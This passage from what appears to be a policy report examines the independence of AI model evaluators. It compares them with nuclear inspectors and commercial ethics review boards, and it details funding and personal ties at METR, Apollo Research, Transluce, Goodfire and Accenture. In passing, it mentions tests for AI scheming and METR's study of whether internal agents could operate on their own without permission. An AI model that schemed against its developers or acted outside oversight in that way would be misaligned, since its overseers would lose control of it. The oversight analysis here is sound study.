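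A long period without a meltdown is limited evidence of safety. Roughly 100 American reactors ran for the 25 years from 2000 without one, which makes about 2,500 reactor-years. If the true risk had been one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, or one in the country every decade, there would still have been about an 8 per cent chance of seeing none. The record makes a risk that high unlikely, but it is too short to distinguish between much smaller risks, and a tenfold difference between those would still matter a lot.

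This matters now because in March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with others, cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, while keeping two resident inspectors at each operating plant. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies this by 25 years of safe operation, improved performance, and the small number of problems that some costly inspections found. These are sensible considerations, but an inspection can find few problems because there are few or because the inspectors don't recognise them, and Davis-Besse was rated green until the damage was discovered.

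The cuts also follow Trump's executive order. Macfarlane and other experts told Nilsen that political pressure was weakening the NRC's independence. In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) supported making the agency more efficient but questioned whether it had properly assessed the combined effect of so many changes on safety and independent oversight. The plants had paid fees for decades, and those fees neither caused this sort of pressure nor protected the agency from it.

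### From reactors to AI models

The NRC can take industry money fairly safely because the law gives it strong powers over the companies that fund it. A reactor needs a licence, which the agency can suspend or revoke, so FirstEnergy had to negotiate. AI developers in most places need no licence, and one that dislikes an evaluator's questions can usually stop answering them.

In most places, AI evaluators have no legal right of entry, so even those who refuse a developer's fee depend on the developer for access. A legal right of entry like the one Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have might improve accuracy more than refusing the fee does.

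Reactors change slowly. The NRC first licensed them for 40 years and has since been granting 20-year extensions, so an inspector has time to learn how a plant normally behaves. AI developers replace their models within months. An evaluator who stays with one developer for several years will get to know the staff and internal systems well, but will have to keep learning new models. Long experience is therefore less useful than it is at a reactor, but the evaluator can still become too friendly with the staff. That is a reason to rotate embedded AI evaluators more quickly than nuclear inspectors, if there are enough qualified people to replace them. The NRC lengthened its limit on how long an inspector can stay at one plant because it didn't have enough qualified replacements.

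Measurement is also harder in AI evaluation. Nuclear engineers could measure a leak in gallons per minute, yet they set a limit 40 times higher than the leak that nearly wore through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. AI evaluators often have no comparable unit, so they may not learn that a threshold was wrong even after an incident.

AI developers also lack the shared liability that gives reactor owners a financial stake in each other's safety. No developer has to help pay for another's accident, and insurance for AI is still at an early stage. Developers may share a reputation to some extent, as the response to the break-ins of summer 2026 suggests. But without something like shared liability, an evaluation body that they funded and ran together would have the same conflict of interest as INPO and much less reason to be strict.

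## Institutional histories: ethics review of research on people

In many countries, medical researchers can't begin an experiment on people until a research ethics committee has approved it. Americans call these committees institutional review boards. They are a useful comparison for AI evaluation because the United States has two kinds of board that do the same job under different conflicts of interest. Some belong to the university or hospital that carries out the research, and others are businesses that charge the drug company whose study they review. If being paid by the company they assess makes reviewers lenient, the commercial boards ought to have a visibly worse record.

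Congress made ethics review boards compulsory for federally funded medical research in 1974, after a series of scandals. In the best known, government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had studied hundreds of Black men, many with syphilis, and failed to offer them penicillin for almost 30 years after it became the standard treatment. Gray (2000) explains that researchers' legitimate desire to answer their questions can conflict with the interests of the people they study, so somebody without a stake in the research should review it first.

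### How a board stops a study

The researcher sends the board a protocol, the written plan of the study, and the consent form that volunteers will sign. An American board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. If a study poses more than minimal risk, a majority of members must meet to discuss it. The board considers whether the plan minimizes risks, whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, whether the researchers will choose volunteers fairly, and whether the form tells people what they need to know. It can approve the study, demand changes or reject it, and must review a risky study again at least once a year while it runs.

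A company can't lawfully start a trial of a new drug without approval from an ethics review board, so the board doesn't have to persuade anybody to act on its concerns.

### Colleagues and clients

Members of university ethics boards are mostly unpaid volunteers who judge their colleagues' work, while their employer hopes to win the grant or the drug company's contract. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed board members at 100 medical schools and 15 research hospitals and found that 36 per cent themselves had some financial relationship with industry, according to Patient Care Online's *Many Clinical Trial Overseers Have Conflicts of Interest*.

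University boards can miss serious risks too. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) describes a trial at 22 American sites that compared the higher and lower ends of the recommended oxygen range for premature babies, to see which better prevented a disease that can cause blindness. More babies died in the low-oxygen group. In 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees government-supported research, found that the University of Alabama at Birmingham's board had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death. The case is not clear-cut, because OHRP then suspended enforcement while it worked out what "foreseeable" should mean.

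A commercial board depends on the sponsors of the studies it reviews, usually drug companies. The sponsor chooses the board, pays it, and can take its next study elsewhere. Commercial boards reviewed 48 per cent of the drug research in the FDA's records in 2021, up from 25 per cent in 2012, though the pandemic may have inflated the later figure by disrupting universities and hospitals. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, did about 92 per cent of that work. GAO calls these boards "independent" because they don't belong to an institution that conducts or sponsors research. An AI developer that promises an "independent" evaluator could likewise mean only that the evaluator is a separate organization, even if the developer pays it.

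### The argument over paid review

Lemmens and Freedman (2000), in *Ethics Review for Sale?*, argued that commercial boards have a structural conflict of interest. The rules of ethics review don't spell out exactly when a risk is reasonable, so it is hard to show that a board reached the wrong answer, which makes the rules about who may decide more important. They compared commercial boards to courts and tribunals, where the law has always treated financial conflicts severely. Few people would accept a judge whose income came from one side of the case, however fair each ruling looked. The same reasoning applies to AI evaluation wherever experts have no agreed way to check a finding.

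*Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliott, 2006) is a debate published in *PLoS Medicine*. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel defended commercial boards, calling profit status "a tax designation, not a quality indicator". He pointed out that universities also gain financially when their boards approve a study, that many non-profit boards charge drug companies similar fees, and that academics have the extra problem of judging colleagues. Several well-known deaths of research volunteers had happened at universities. He added that the FDA had sent only one warning letter to a commercial board, compared with hundreds to non-profit ones.

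The letters are weaker evidence than they look, because there were far more non-profit boards to warn. GAO's later figures are less favourable to commercial boards. Between 2010 and 2021, 7 per cent of FDA inspections at commercial boards led to regulatory action, compared with 4 per cent of inspections overall. But only about 2 per cent of boards are commercial, so the 7 per cent probably represents a handful of inspections and doesn't show that commercial boards are worse.

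Emanuel also wrote, mistakenly, that OHRP had called in the largest commercial board, Western Institutional Review Board, to re-review studies at universities whose research it had suspended. He took this as a vote of confidence. In *Research Ethics Boards*, a letter to the journal, Shamoo and Woeckner (2006) reported that OHRP's director denied ever having called in the board for this purpose.

On the other side, Lemmens and Elliott relied heavily on scandals. In Basel, Switzerland, the director of a company that ran drug trials was also the local director of the commercial board that approved them. The owner of an American clinic founded a board whose members included his business partner and his lawyer. Emanuel replied, fairly, that such cases prove little about the large commercial boards. But Lemmens and Elliott answered persuasively that outsiders can rarely tell whether money has influenced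 a reviewer, which is why conflict-of-interest rules exist. Thompson's account of conflicts of interest rests on the same point. Lemmens and Elliott's other main argument was that a sponsor who finds one board too strict can go to another.

Letters defending two commercial boards appeared under the same title as Shamoo and Woeckner's. Bowen (2006), writing for Western, said that it kept ethics review completely separate from its business and respected rejections as much as approvals. Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman (2006), who served on a Canadian commercial board, explained that it paid outside consultants for their time and gave them no share in the business. This protects the reviewer's independence better than the firm's, because the reviewer earns the same for a rejection, while the firm that picks the reviewers still wants the sponsor to come back.

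### What speed is worth

Two commercial boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks. Four boards are too few for a reliable average, but most of the experts GAO interviewed also thought commercial boards were faster.

Commercial boards can review research quickly without being careless, because they can pay their members, meet several times a week and hire trained staff. A volunteer professor has to fit reviews around other work, and patients waiting for a new drug gain nothing from the delay.

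Speed is more worrying when the company's income depends on it. The journalist Sue Coons reports that Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, is concerned that commercial boards under pressure from investors may do only the minimum that the rules require, though she doesn't accuse them of breaking the rules. In The New York Times' *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research*, three former Advarra employees described quotas for processing consent forms. Advarra denied having any.

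The newspaper also found that the parent company of Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes drug Ozempic, had bought part of WCG in late 2019. WCG had reviewed 17 of Novo's trials in roughly seven years before the investment, and at least 46 in the six years after. The investment may explain only part of the increase, because Novo was testing Ozempic's main ingredient for many new uses in those years and commercial boards were gaining business generally. WCG's deliberations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it was lenient with Novo. WCG now earns more from helping companies run trials than from reviewing them. Accenture is in a similar position with Anthropic.

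### The undercover test

In 2008 GAO investigators began an undercover test of the system, and Kutz (2009) described the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. The investigators invented a medical device company and asked three real commercial boards to approve a trial of its product. The imaginary device was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and it matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators put together a vague protocol from material on the internet and forged a medical licence for the lead researcher.

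One board asked for minor edits, including a simpler consent form, and approved the trial by seven votes to none. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and nobody checked the FDA's online database, which had no record of it. The other two boards asked for much more information, including the results of animal tests mentioned in the protocol, so the investigators gave up. A member of one later called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

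All three boards charged for their reviews, so payment alone can't explain why only one approved the trial. The investigators tested only commercial boards, and chose ones with relatively light paperwork, so the results don't show how commercial and university boards compare or how often either kind fails. But they do show how much a sponsor can gain by choosing its own reviewer. A real company with a dangerous device could have gone to all three boards and used the one approval, and the two careful boards would have lost a customer.

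The investigators also set up a fake board that had no medical expertise and used a mailbox as its office, and they advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol, hoping to add a clinic to a trial that involved invasive surgery. Five others asked about its services. The Department of Health and Human Services listed the board in its online directory without checking whether it was real. The department had three employees handling about 600 registrations and related applications a month.

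ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the board that had approved the device as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast admitted weaknesses in its system and promised reforms, but it soon announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, as Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported. A bad reputation can therefore destroy a lenient reviewer. But exposing Coast took government investigators who knew the right answer in advance, because its ordinary clients had little reason to complain about an easy approval.

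### No good measure of a good review

GAO's 2023 review still found no validated measure of how well boards protect people. If a volunteer is hurt, the cause may be the sponsor, the researcher or bad luck, and the board's contribution is difficult to isolate. A board may do its best work by changing a protocol and preventing an injury that nobody hears about. Boards mostly track what they can count, such as turnaround times and customer satisfaction.

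Government inspections don't fill the gap. The FDA carried out about 133 a year between 2010 and 2021, and OHRP about seven, covering less than 1 per cent of the boards it oversees. When the FDA formally warned or restricted a board, the most common problems were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Arnold Ventures points out in its policy brief *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* that a board could pass an inspection while approving studies that put patients at unreasonable risk.

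The FDA has since found that commercial boards review about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 per cent of the boards it selected for inspection in 2023 and 2024. That low share may reflect how few commercial boards there are, but a mistake at a very large one can affect many more people. The FDA now plans to inspect each of them at least every five years. GAO also recommended that the government look for ways to measure boards' effectiveness, for instance by sending them mock protocols. In 2026 GAO still listed that recommendation and the three others from its review as open.

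Emanuel urged his opponents to "stick to the data", but neither side has the data it needs, even after half a century of compulsory review.

### Safeguards

The quality of a review is hard to measure, so many of the safeguards concern who takes part in it. Members with a conflict of interest must recuse themselves from the review and may only answer the board's questions. Typically, the board asks new members to declare their interests and keeps them away from studies that pose a conflict. The chair or staff remind everyone of the rule at the start of each meeting. A conflicted member should leave the room and not vote, and the minutes should record this.

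Members don't always comply. GAO cites a later survey by Campbell's team in which 25 per cent of academic board members with conflicts had voted on a study that posed a conflict for them, and 32 per cent had not always left the room. But the share who didn't always declare their conflicts had fallen from 45 to 20 per cent in about a decade.

Recusal also can't remove a conflict that the whole organisation has. If a university owns part of the drug being studied, or a commercial board needs the sponsor's business, every member works for an interested party. Federal rules don't require boards to manage this problem, but universities may send the study to an outside board, and some commercial boards keep their sales staff out of meetings and forbid reviewers to own shares in the company.

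Outside members are meant to make ethics boards more independent, since they don't depend on the institution for a job. Every board must have at least one, but it can vote when that person is absent. Some boards require an outsider at every meeting, but a single outsider on a board of five or more can still be outvoted.

American rules don't prevent a sponsor from trying a second board after the first has refused. The FDA considered regulating this and decided against it in 2006. Lemmens and Elliott (2006) complained that the agency had relied on comments, mostly from the industry, saying that such shopping was not a serious concern. After its scandal, Basel gave each approved board sole authority over its own cases, so a sponsor had only one place to apply, and it approved no commercial boards. The Swiss Supreme Court upheld the rules. France and Denmark had given committees exclusive territories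 by the early 1990s.

Since 2020, American studies that involve several institutions and receive federal health funding have generally had to use a single review board. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed a similar rule for the research it regulates. A single review avoids much duplicated work, but it also removes the chance that a strict board at one hospital will notice what another missed, so the choice of board matters more.

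An ethics board judges the plan for a trial but doesn't normally follow the results as they come in. Many large trials therefore have a separate data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians. Often neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug, so they can't tell whether it is causing deaths. The committee can compare the groups during the trial and recommend stopping if the drug proves harmful, or if it works so well that withholding it from the other patients would be wrong. The sponsor usually makes the final decision and pays the committee, so the committee isn't financially independent. Its value comes partly from keeping interim results away from the people running the trial, who might otherwise change the trial in response.

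### What AI evaluators could copy

Recusal would be the easiest safeguard to adopt. An evaluator's staff could stand aside if they owned shares in the developer, had applied for a job there or were married to one of its employees. AEF-1's questions about conflicts of interest could help to identify these staff. But recusal would be difficult for a small nonprofit that has only two or three people who can run a particular test.

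Limiting developers' ability to shop for evaluators is at least as important, especially if outside evaluation becomes compulsory. Drug companies must get an ethics board's approval, and many look for a board that will give it quickly. GAO's fake board attracted a customer under this system. AI developers that had to hire an auditor but could choose which one would have a similar reason to look for a lenient one, and the White House accord does nothing to prevent this.

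Without a law, AI evaluators would find it much harder to copy an ethics board's authority to stop a project. Researchers are legally obliged to submit their protocols to the board, which can delay a study by withholding approval if their answers to its questions are incomplete. An AI evaluator tests a system that the developer has allowed it to see, and usually can't delay the release if the developer doesn't answer its questions.

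AI evaluators have an advantage over ethics boards because they can test a model themselves, which produces evidence that the developer didn't write. Ethics boards mostly read documents and take them on trust, and none of the three boards in GAO's test questioned the forged medical licence. An auditor that only reads a developer's account of its own safety work could be misled as easily as the seven people at Coast.

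## Who pays AI evaluators: the public record

AI developers run most of the published evaluations of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers' own staff ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, about two per system card. The argument over evaluators' independence therefore concerns only about a third of the evaluations in these documents.

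There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones recur across developers. Developers fund some of the evaluators whose work they cite. Evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is more concentrated than chance would produce. This doesn't show that the concentration does any harm. Few donors are interested in AI evaluation, so those who are were likely to fund several of the same organisations. But one donor's change of mind could hurt several evaluators at once. In September, according to AFP, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

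The researchers call the map preliminary, and it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. It misses any outside tests that developers left out of their system cards. A simple count also gives an afternoon's test the same weight as an investigation that took weeks. Tracing funding can't show whether evaluators with developer funding reach more favorable conclusions than the others.

### METR's donors and free tokens

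METR gets most of its money from donations. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding programme housed at the conference organiser TED), foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which pool money from many donors, have also contributed. METR also receives public money. Britain's AI Security Institute funds it, and the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, pays it for technical advice on the risk of losing control of AI. METR describes that contract as a small part of its income.

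In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Some coverage gave a headline figure of $142 million a year, which is the six-month total doubled. METR has about 35 employees, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), an essay that is otherwise very critical of the organisation. The commitments equal about $2 million per employee, though donors may spread them over several years.

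METR refuses developers' fees, but it is short of researchers rather than money. Barnes has said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, Business Standard reports. Money still affects hiring, because METR wants people who could otherwise work for a developer. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR described developers' pay as "skyrocketing" and said that fundraising limited its recruitment to some degree.

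METR's rule against developer money has become stricter since that appeal. METR was then open to donations from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Now it can't accept any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to its *Why donate?* page. Under the old rule, an evaluator could have drawn 49 per cent of its funding from Anthropic's engineers and still truthfully said that it took no money from AI companies, though METR may never have come near that limit. Readers who see "no money from AI companies" need to know how the evaluator defines it. Even the current wording doesn't mention former employees who kept their shares or outside investors in a developer, and most of the criticism of METR's donors concerns investors.

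METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes the policy as saying that METR "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders", which is an aim rather than a rule. The policy also states that METR has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company. If METR can't remove a conflict, it promises to disclose it in the relevant report.

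The main exception to METR's refusal is tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and bill for the use of their models. METR gets what it calls "significant free tokens" from companies it assesses. Gyges objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, and estimates that METR's would be worth many millions of dollars if it could resell them, though Gyges is sure it never would.

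The objection is weaker when METR uses free tokens to test the donor's model. Those tokens are part of the cost of the evaluation, and a financial auditor doesn't pay to look at the client's books either. But METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering. These are much more like income, because they save METR money it would otherwise have to raise. A reader would need to know what they are worth to judge how much METR would lose if a developer cut off the supply.

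### Accenture is also a customer

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is nearly the reverse of METR's. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, although it had proposed pooled or government funding in a policy framework in June. When the partnership was announced, Anthropic was also discussing similar pilots with METR and other nonprofits, with the nonprofits covering their own costs.

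Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. It will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Together they would spend an average of at least $400 million a year, in a field where METR's $71 million in six months is considered a large sum. These figures give an idea of the scale, but they are not the fee for evaluating Anthropic.

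Anthropic and Accenture already had close business ties. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group, with a consulting practice built around Anthropic's Claude models and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

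Being a customer could make Accenture a better evaluator in one respect. A firm that runs Claude throughout its business has good reason to want to know if Claude is dangerous, and it has some leverage that a small nonprofit lacks, because Anthropic would not want to lose it as a customer. But Accenture could get what it needs as a customer from a private warning. Public bad news about Claude would put off clients and hurt a consulting practice built around it.

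That stake would survive a change in who pays for the evaluation. If a government fund took over the fee tomorrow, Accenture would still be selling its expertise in the product it was evaluating. The other business may therefore be a more serious conflict of interest than the fee, which is probably small beside the revenue of such a large firm. (Faculty's own managers might see it differently, like the accounting partner whose career depends on one client.)

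The agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can use other evaluators. By mid-October Anthropic had added METR and SecureBio, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees had company hardware and office space at Anthropic. This is more in-kind support, though it would be hard to work inside a company without it. Anthropic now has a paid evaluator and one that refuses payment. If both publish detailed findings on the same models, readers will be able to compare them, but only roughly. Anthropic has given METR deeper access than its other evaluators, so any difference in the findings might come from access rather than payment.

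### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements as the first phase of OpenAI's embedded evaluations. Finding out which of the four firms OpenAI pays is harder than it should be. The best evidence is general policies, most of which predate the agreements.

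OpenAI's policy is to offer every outside assessor direct payment, free or subsidised use of its models, or both. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) states that no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline compensation, so what each of the four receives depends on what it is willing to accept.

| Assessor | Type of organisation | Does OpenAI pay it? |
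|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Not in money, under METR's own rules, but OpenAI has given it free tokens |
| Apollo Research | Founded as a nonprofit, now becoming a public benefit corporation | Probably, since it normally asks for a market-rate fee |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Unclear |
| Goodfire | Commercial company | Unclear |

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means working covertly against their developers' intentions. Its approach to payment is almost the opposite of METR's. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the organisations it does evaluations for to pay a fair market price, because it wants the field to develop like larger, established industries. It won't accept payment that depends on the outcome. It also refuses other grants or investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects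 to evaluate, and bars staff from taking part in evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

This policy is coherent because a fee buys a defined piece of work, whereas a general grant from a developer would create a vaguer sense of obligation. Charging for evaluations also lets an evaluator spend less time seeking money from philanthropists. But Apollo still needs to win its next contract. A recusal rule can deal with an employee who owns shares in OpenAI, but not with an organisation that needs OpenAI's business, and recusal has the same limit on a commercial ethics board.

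Apollo Research has also received charitable money. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $2,178,700 for Apollo's general support, after an earlier grant in 2023. Since then Apollo has decided to become a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for shareholders but commits itself to a public purpose. Apollo says it had discussed this possibility openly since 2023 and had told its donors about it. Unlike a nonprofit, the company would have shareholders, who might reasonably expect it to keep its customers.

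Transluce builds tools that help people oversee AI systems, and it raises donations, including through Manifund, a website for charitable funding. In its appeal there, Transluce says developers have used its tools to align models such as Claude 4. This gives it a working relationship with developers beyond its evaluations, but doesn't show whether any of them pays it. Under OpenAI's standing offer, Transluce could have charged for its 2026 assessment of the quality of OpenAI's own tests.

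Goodfire is the assessor whose independence looks most doubtful, though not because of any known fee. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will use its own software to monitor OpenAI's training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems right. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but the owners of a company that a developer might want to buy could gain far more from a sale than from any evaluation fee, and a list of payments received would not reveal this.

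Other evaluators charge openly. Vals AI, a start-up founded in 2024, charges AI companies to test how well models do professional work in fields such as law and finance. Cadena 3's *Vals, respaldada por Andreessen Horowitz, busca ser el estándar* reports that Vals has raised $40 million from investors. Its co-founder, Rayan Krishnan, compares AI companies paying for the tests to students paying the College Board to take the SAT, the American university entrance exam.

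The comparison with the SAT is less reassuring than it sounds. So many students pay for the SAT that the College Board can disappoint any one of them without noticing the loss, whereas Vals had eight employees and sells to an industry with a few very large customers. Universities would also stop using the SAT if everybody got a good score. Business customers might eventually put similar pressure on Vals, since they lose money when a model does worse at legal work than its score suggested. It is harder to think of a customer who would quickly notice that an evaluator had understated a model's tendency to deceive.

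### METR's ties to Anthropic

David Sacks and other critics argue that refusing fees does not make METR independent of Anthropic, because its donors, staff and friends overlap with Anthropic's. Some of these ties are well documented.

The donors are the most complicated part. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes, as cited by Protos, estimated that the stake was worth $500 million that November and could be as much as 0.8 per cent of the company. At the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, 0.8 per cent would be worth more than $7 billion. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, is the founding partner of Coefficient Giving, which Gyges describes as the main source of charitable money for work on AI.

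Under its old name, Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began as a team. Gyges writes that METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient, but that its latest funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which Coefficient had funded. If that grant is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14 per cent, close to the share at which an auditor's independence from a client comes into question under other industries' rules. Coefficient isn't METR's client, and the money reached METR through another organisation, but the sum is too large to dismiss. METR's published list of supporters names neither Coefficient nor RAND, although METR acknowledges that the list is incomplete.

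METR has personal ties to Coefficient and to AI developers. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked him in some of its early work, and several prominent METR employees previously held prominent roles at Coefficient. METR's staff also includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape. METR has disclosed, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff.

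Nobody disputes METR's own disclosure, and Moskovitz has confirmed the shareholding. The critics have much less evidence for the further conclusions they draw. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on a tacit understanding that it would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. Gyges also hints that people from METR and Anthropic have lived together or dated. That would matter a good deal if it involved the people doing the assessment, but Gyges gives no names or dates.

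The Substack author Kevin Bass went much further in a post on X that drew nearly five million views. He alleged that frightening news coverage of AI raises the value of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, which help to fund METR, which then gives Anthropic suspiciously positive reviews. Protos reported the claim without checking it. To support it, Bass would have to show that METR's reviews were more favorable than the evidence justified and that its donors' shares were the reason, and grant records can't show either.

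The people Bass accused have replied to some of his charges. Moskovitz said that the foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit. That answers a charge of greed, but a foundation can have a financial interest too. If Anthropic's value collapsed, the foundation could lose billions of dollars that it might otherwise have given away, and even an unselfish donor could mind that very much. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, said that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. This is a fair correction, but it matters less if the same couple's money supports both. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which is a good answer to a question about fees, but the critics are asking about donors and friends.

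It also isn't obvious which way these ties would push METR. Many of its donors give money because they fear an AI catastrophe, so METR might try to please them by warning of danger too readily, which is closer to what Trump administration officials seem to suspect. Both accusations could be true, since METR could exaggerate the dangers of AI in general while being lenient toward Anthropic. If so, its reports on Anthropic should be more lenient than its reports on OpenAI when the facts are similar. Comparing those reports would provide much better evidence than listing more grants and marriages.

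Gyges's one constructive suggestion is that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR would then be paying for its own audit. Financial auditors must follow detailed rules about relatives, housemates and former employers, and METR could check how many of its staff would meet them. The NRC already requires its resident inspectors to disclose earlier relationships with a plant's staff.

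### Ties between evaluators

Evaluators also have ties to one another. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a twelve-organisation association that METR (2026) says it helped to launch. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another member organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. He also directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of METR's funders. Bak-Coleman argues that most of the forum's members grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have put a lot of money into AI safety.

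Bak-Coleman is not a neutral observer, since he regards the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as a crank claim. It isn't sinister that people in a field of a few hundred have worked together, but the overlap matters because METR and Transluce are both assessing OpenAI, and readers may take agreement between them as confirmation.

How much a second opinion adds depends on whether the two evaluators make the same mistakes. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a second clean report cut the chance of a serious problem from 4.8 per cent to about 1 per cent, but only if the two evaluators' mistakes were independent. If evaluators all miss exactly the same problems, the chance stays at 4.8 per cent however many of them report. Real evaluators will fall somewhere in between. Two organisations with similar donors, training and ideas about which dangers matter will probably share more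 mistakes than two that have little in common, even if neither takes any money from developers.

Accenture's staff have a different professional background from METR's and might notice things that METR's staff would not think to look for. The same is true of government institutes and of academics who have no interest in effective altruism.

### The researchers' letter

More than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, set out their own standard for independence in the letter of 18 September, which Bak-Coleman attributes to the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard's three conditions concerned ownership, other business with the developer, and payment or other reward that depends on the findings.

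The condition about payment is weaker than it may look. OpenAI had already declared, ten months earlier, that it never makes payment contingent on results, and Apollo had already refused to accept such payment. A large developer is very unlikely to sign a contract that openly pays more for a favourable report, because it would be too embarrassing. A more realistic worry is that a developer pays a flat fee and then lets the findings influence whether it hires the evaluator again. The letter's phrase "other reward" could arguably cover a renewed contract, but a developer can always find another reason for dropping an evaluator, and outsiders could not prove that the findings were the cause. A fixed fee also does not rule out sincere bias, as Moore and colleagues found with their buyers' and sellers' agents.

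The condition on other business is much stricter, and Accenture plainly seems to fail it. The ownership condition would have disqualified Goodfire if it had accepted OpenAI's money. A developer that took the letter seriously would therefore have to drop some evaluators but could keep paying others.

There is a decent argument for not going further and banning all payment from developers. A ban would rule out Apollo, one of the few organisations that specialise in testing for scheming. It would also leave evaluators dependent on philanthropists, whose influence critics of METR complain about, until pooled or government money arrives on a large scale. However, an association of evaluators has its own reasons not to condemn fees, even if some of its members refuse them. The researchers also described their conditions as a minimum.

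The three conditions, as AFP quoted them, do not cover donors, former jobs or friendships. They also do not stop the developer from choosing the evaluator. CNA reported that experts raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI.

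## What evaluators are allowed to see and say: contracts and disclosures

An evaluator that turns down a developer's money still has to accept the developer's terms. These terms determine which models and records it can see, how long it has, which employees it can talk to and what it can publish. METR, which refuses developers' fees, has given the frankest account of how much its work depends on their cooperation.

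### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR studied whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating on their own, without anyone's knowledge or permission. It published the results that May as the *Frontier Risk Report*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided how much of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report afterward.

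The four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement, because earlier agreements had required it to submit some of its reports to companies for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, but told them it was giving notice, not asking permission. In response to their comments, it made minor edits that corrected details or added information.

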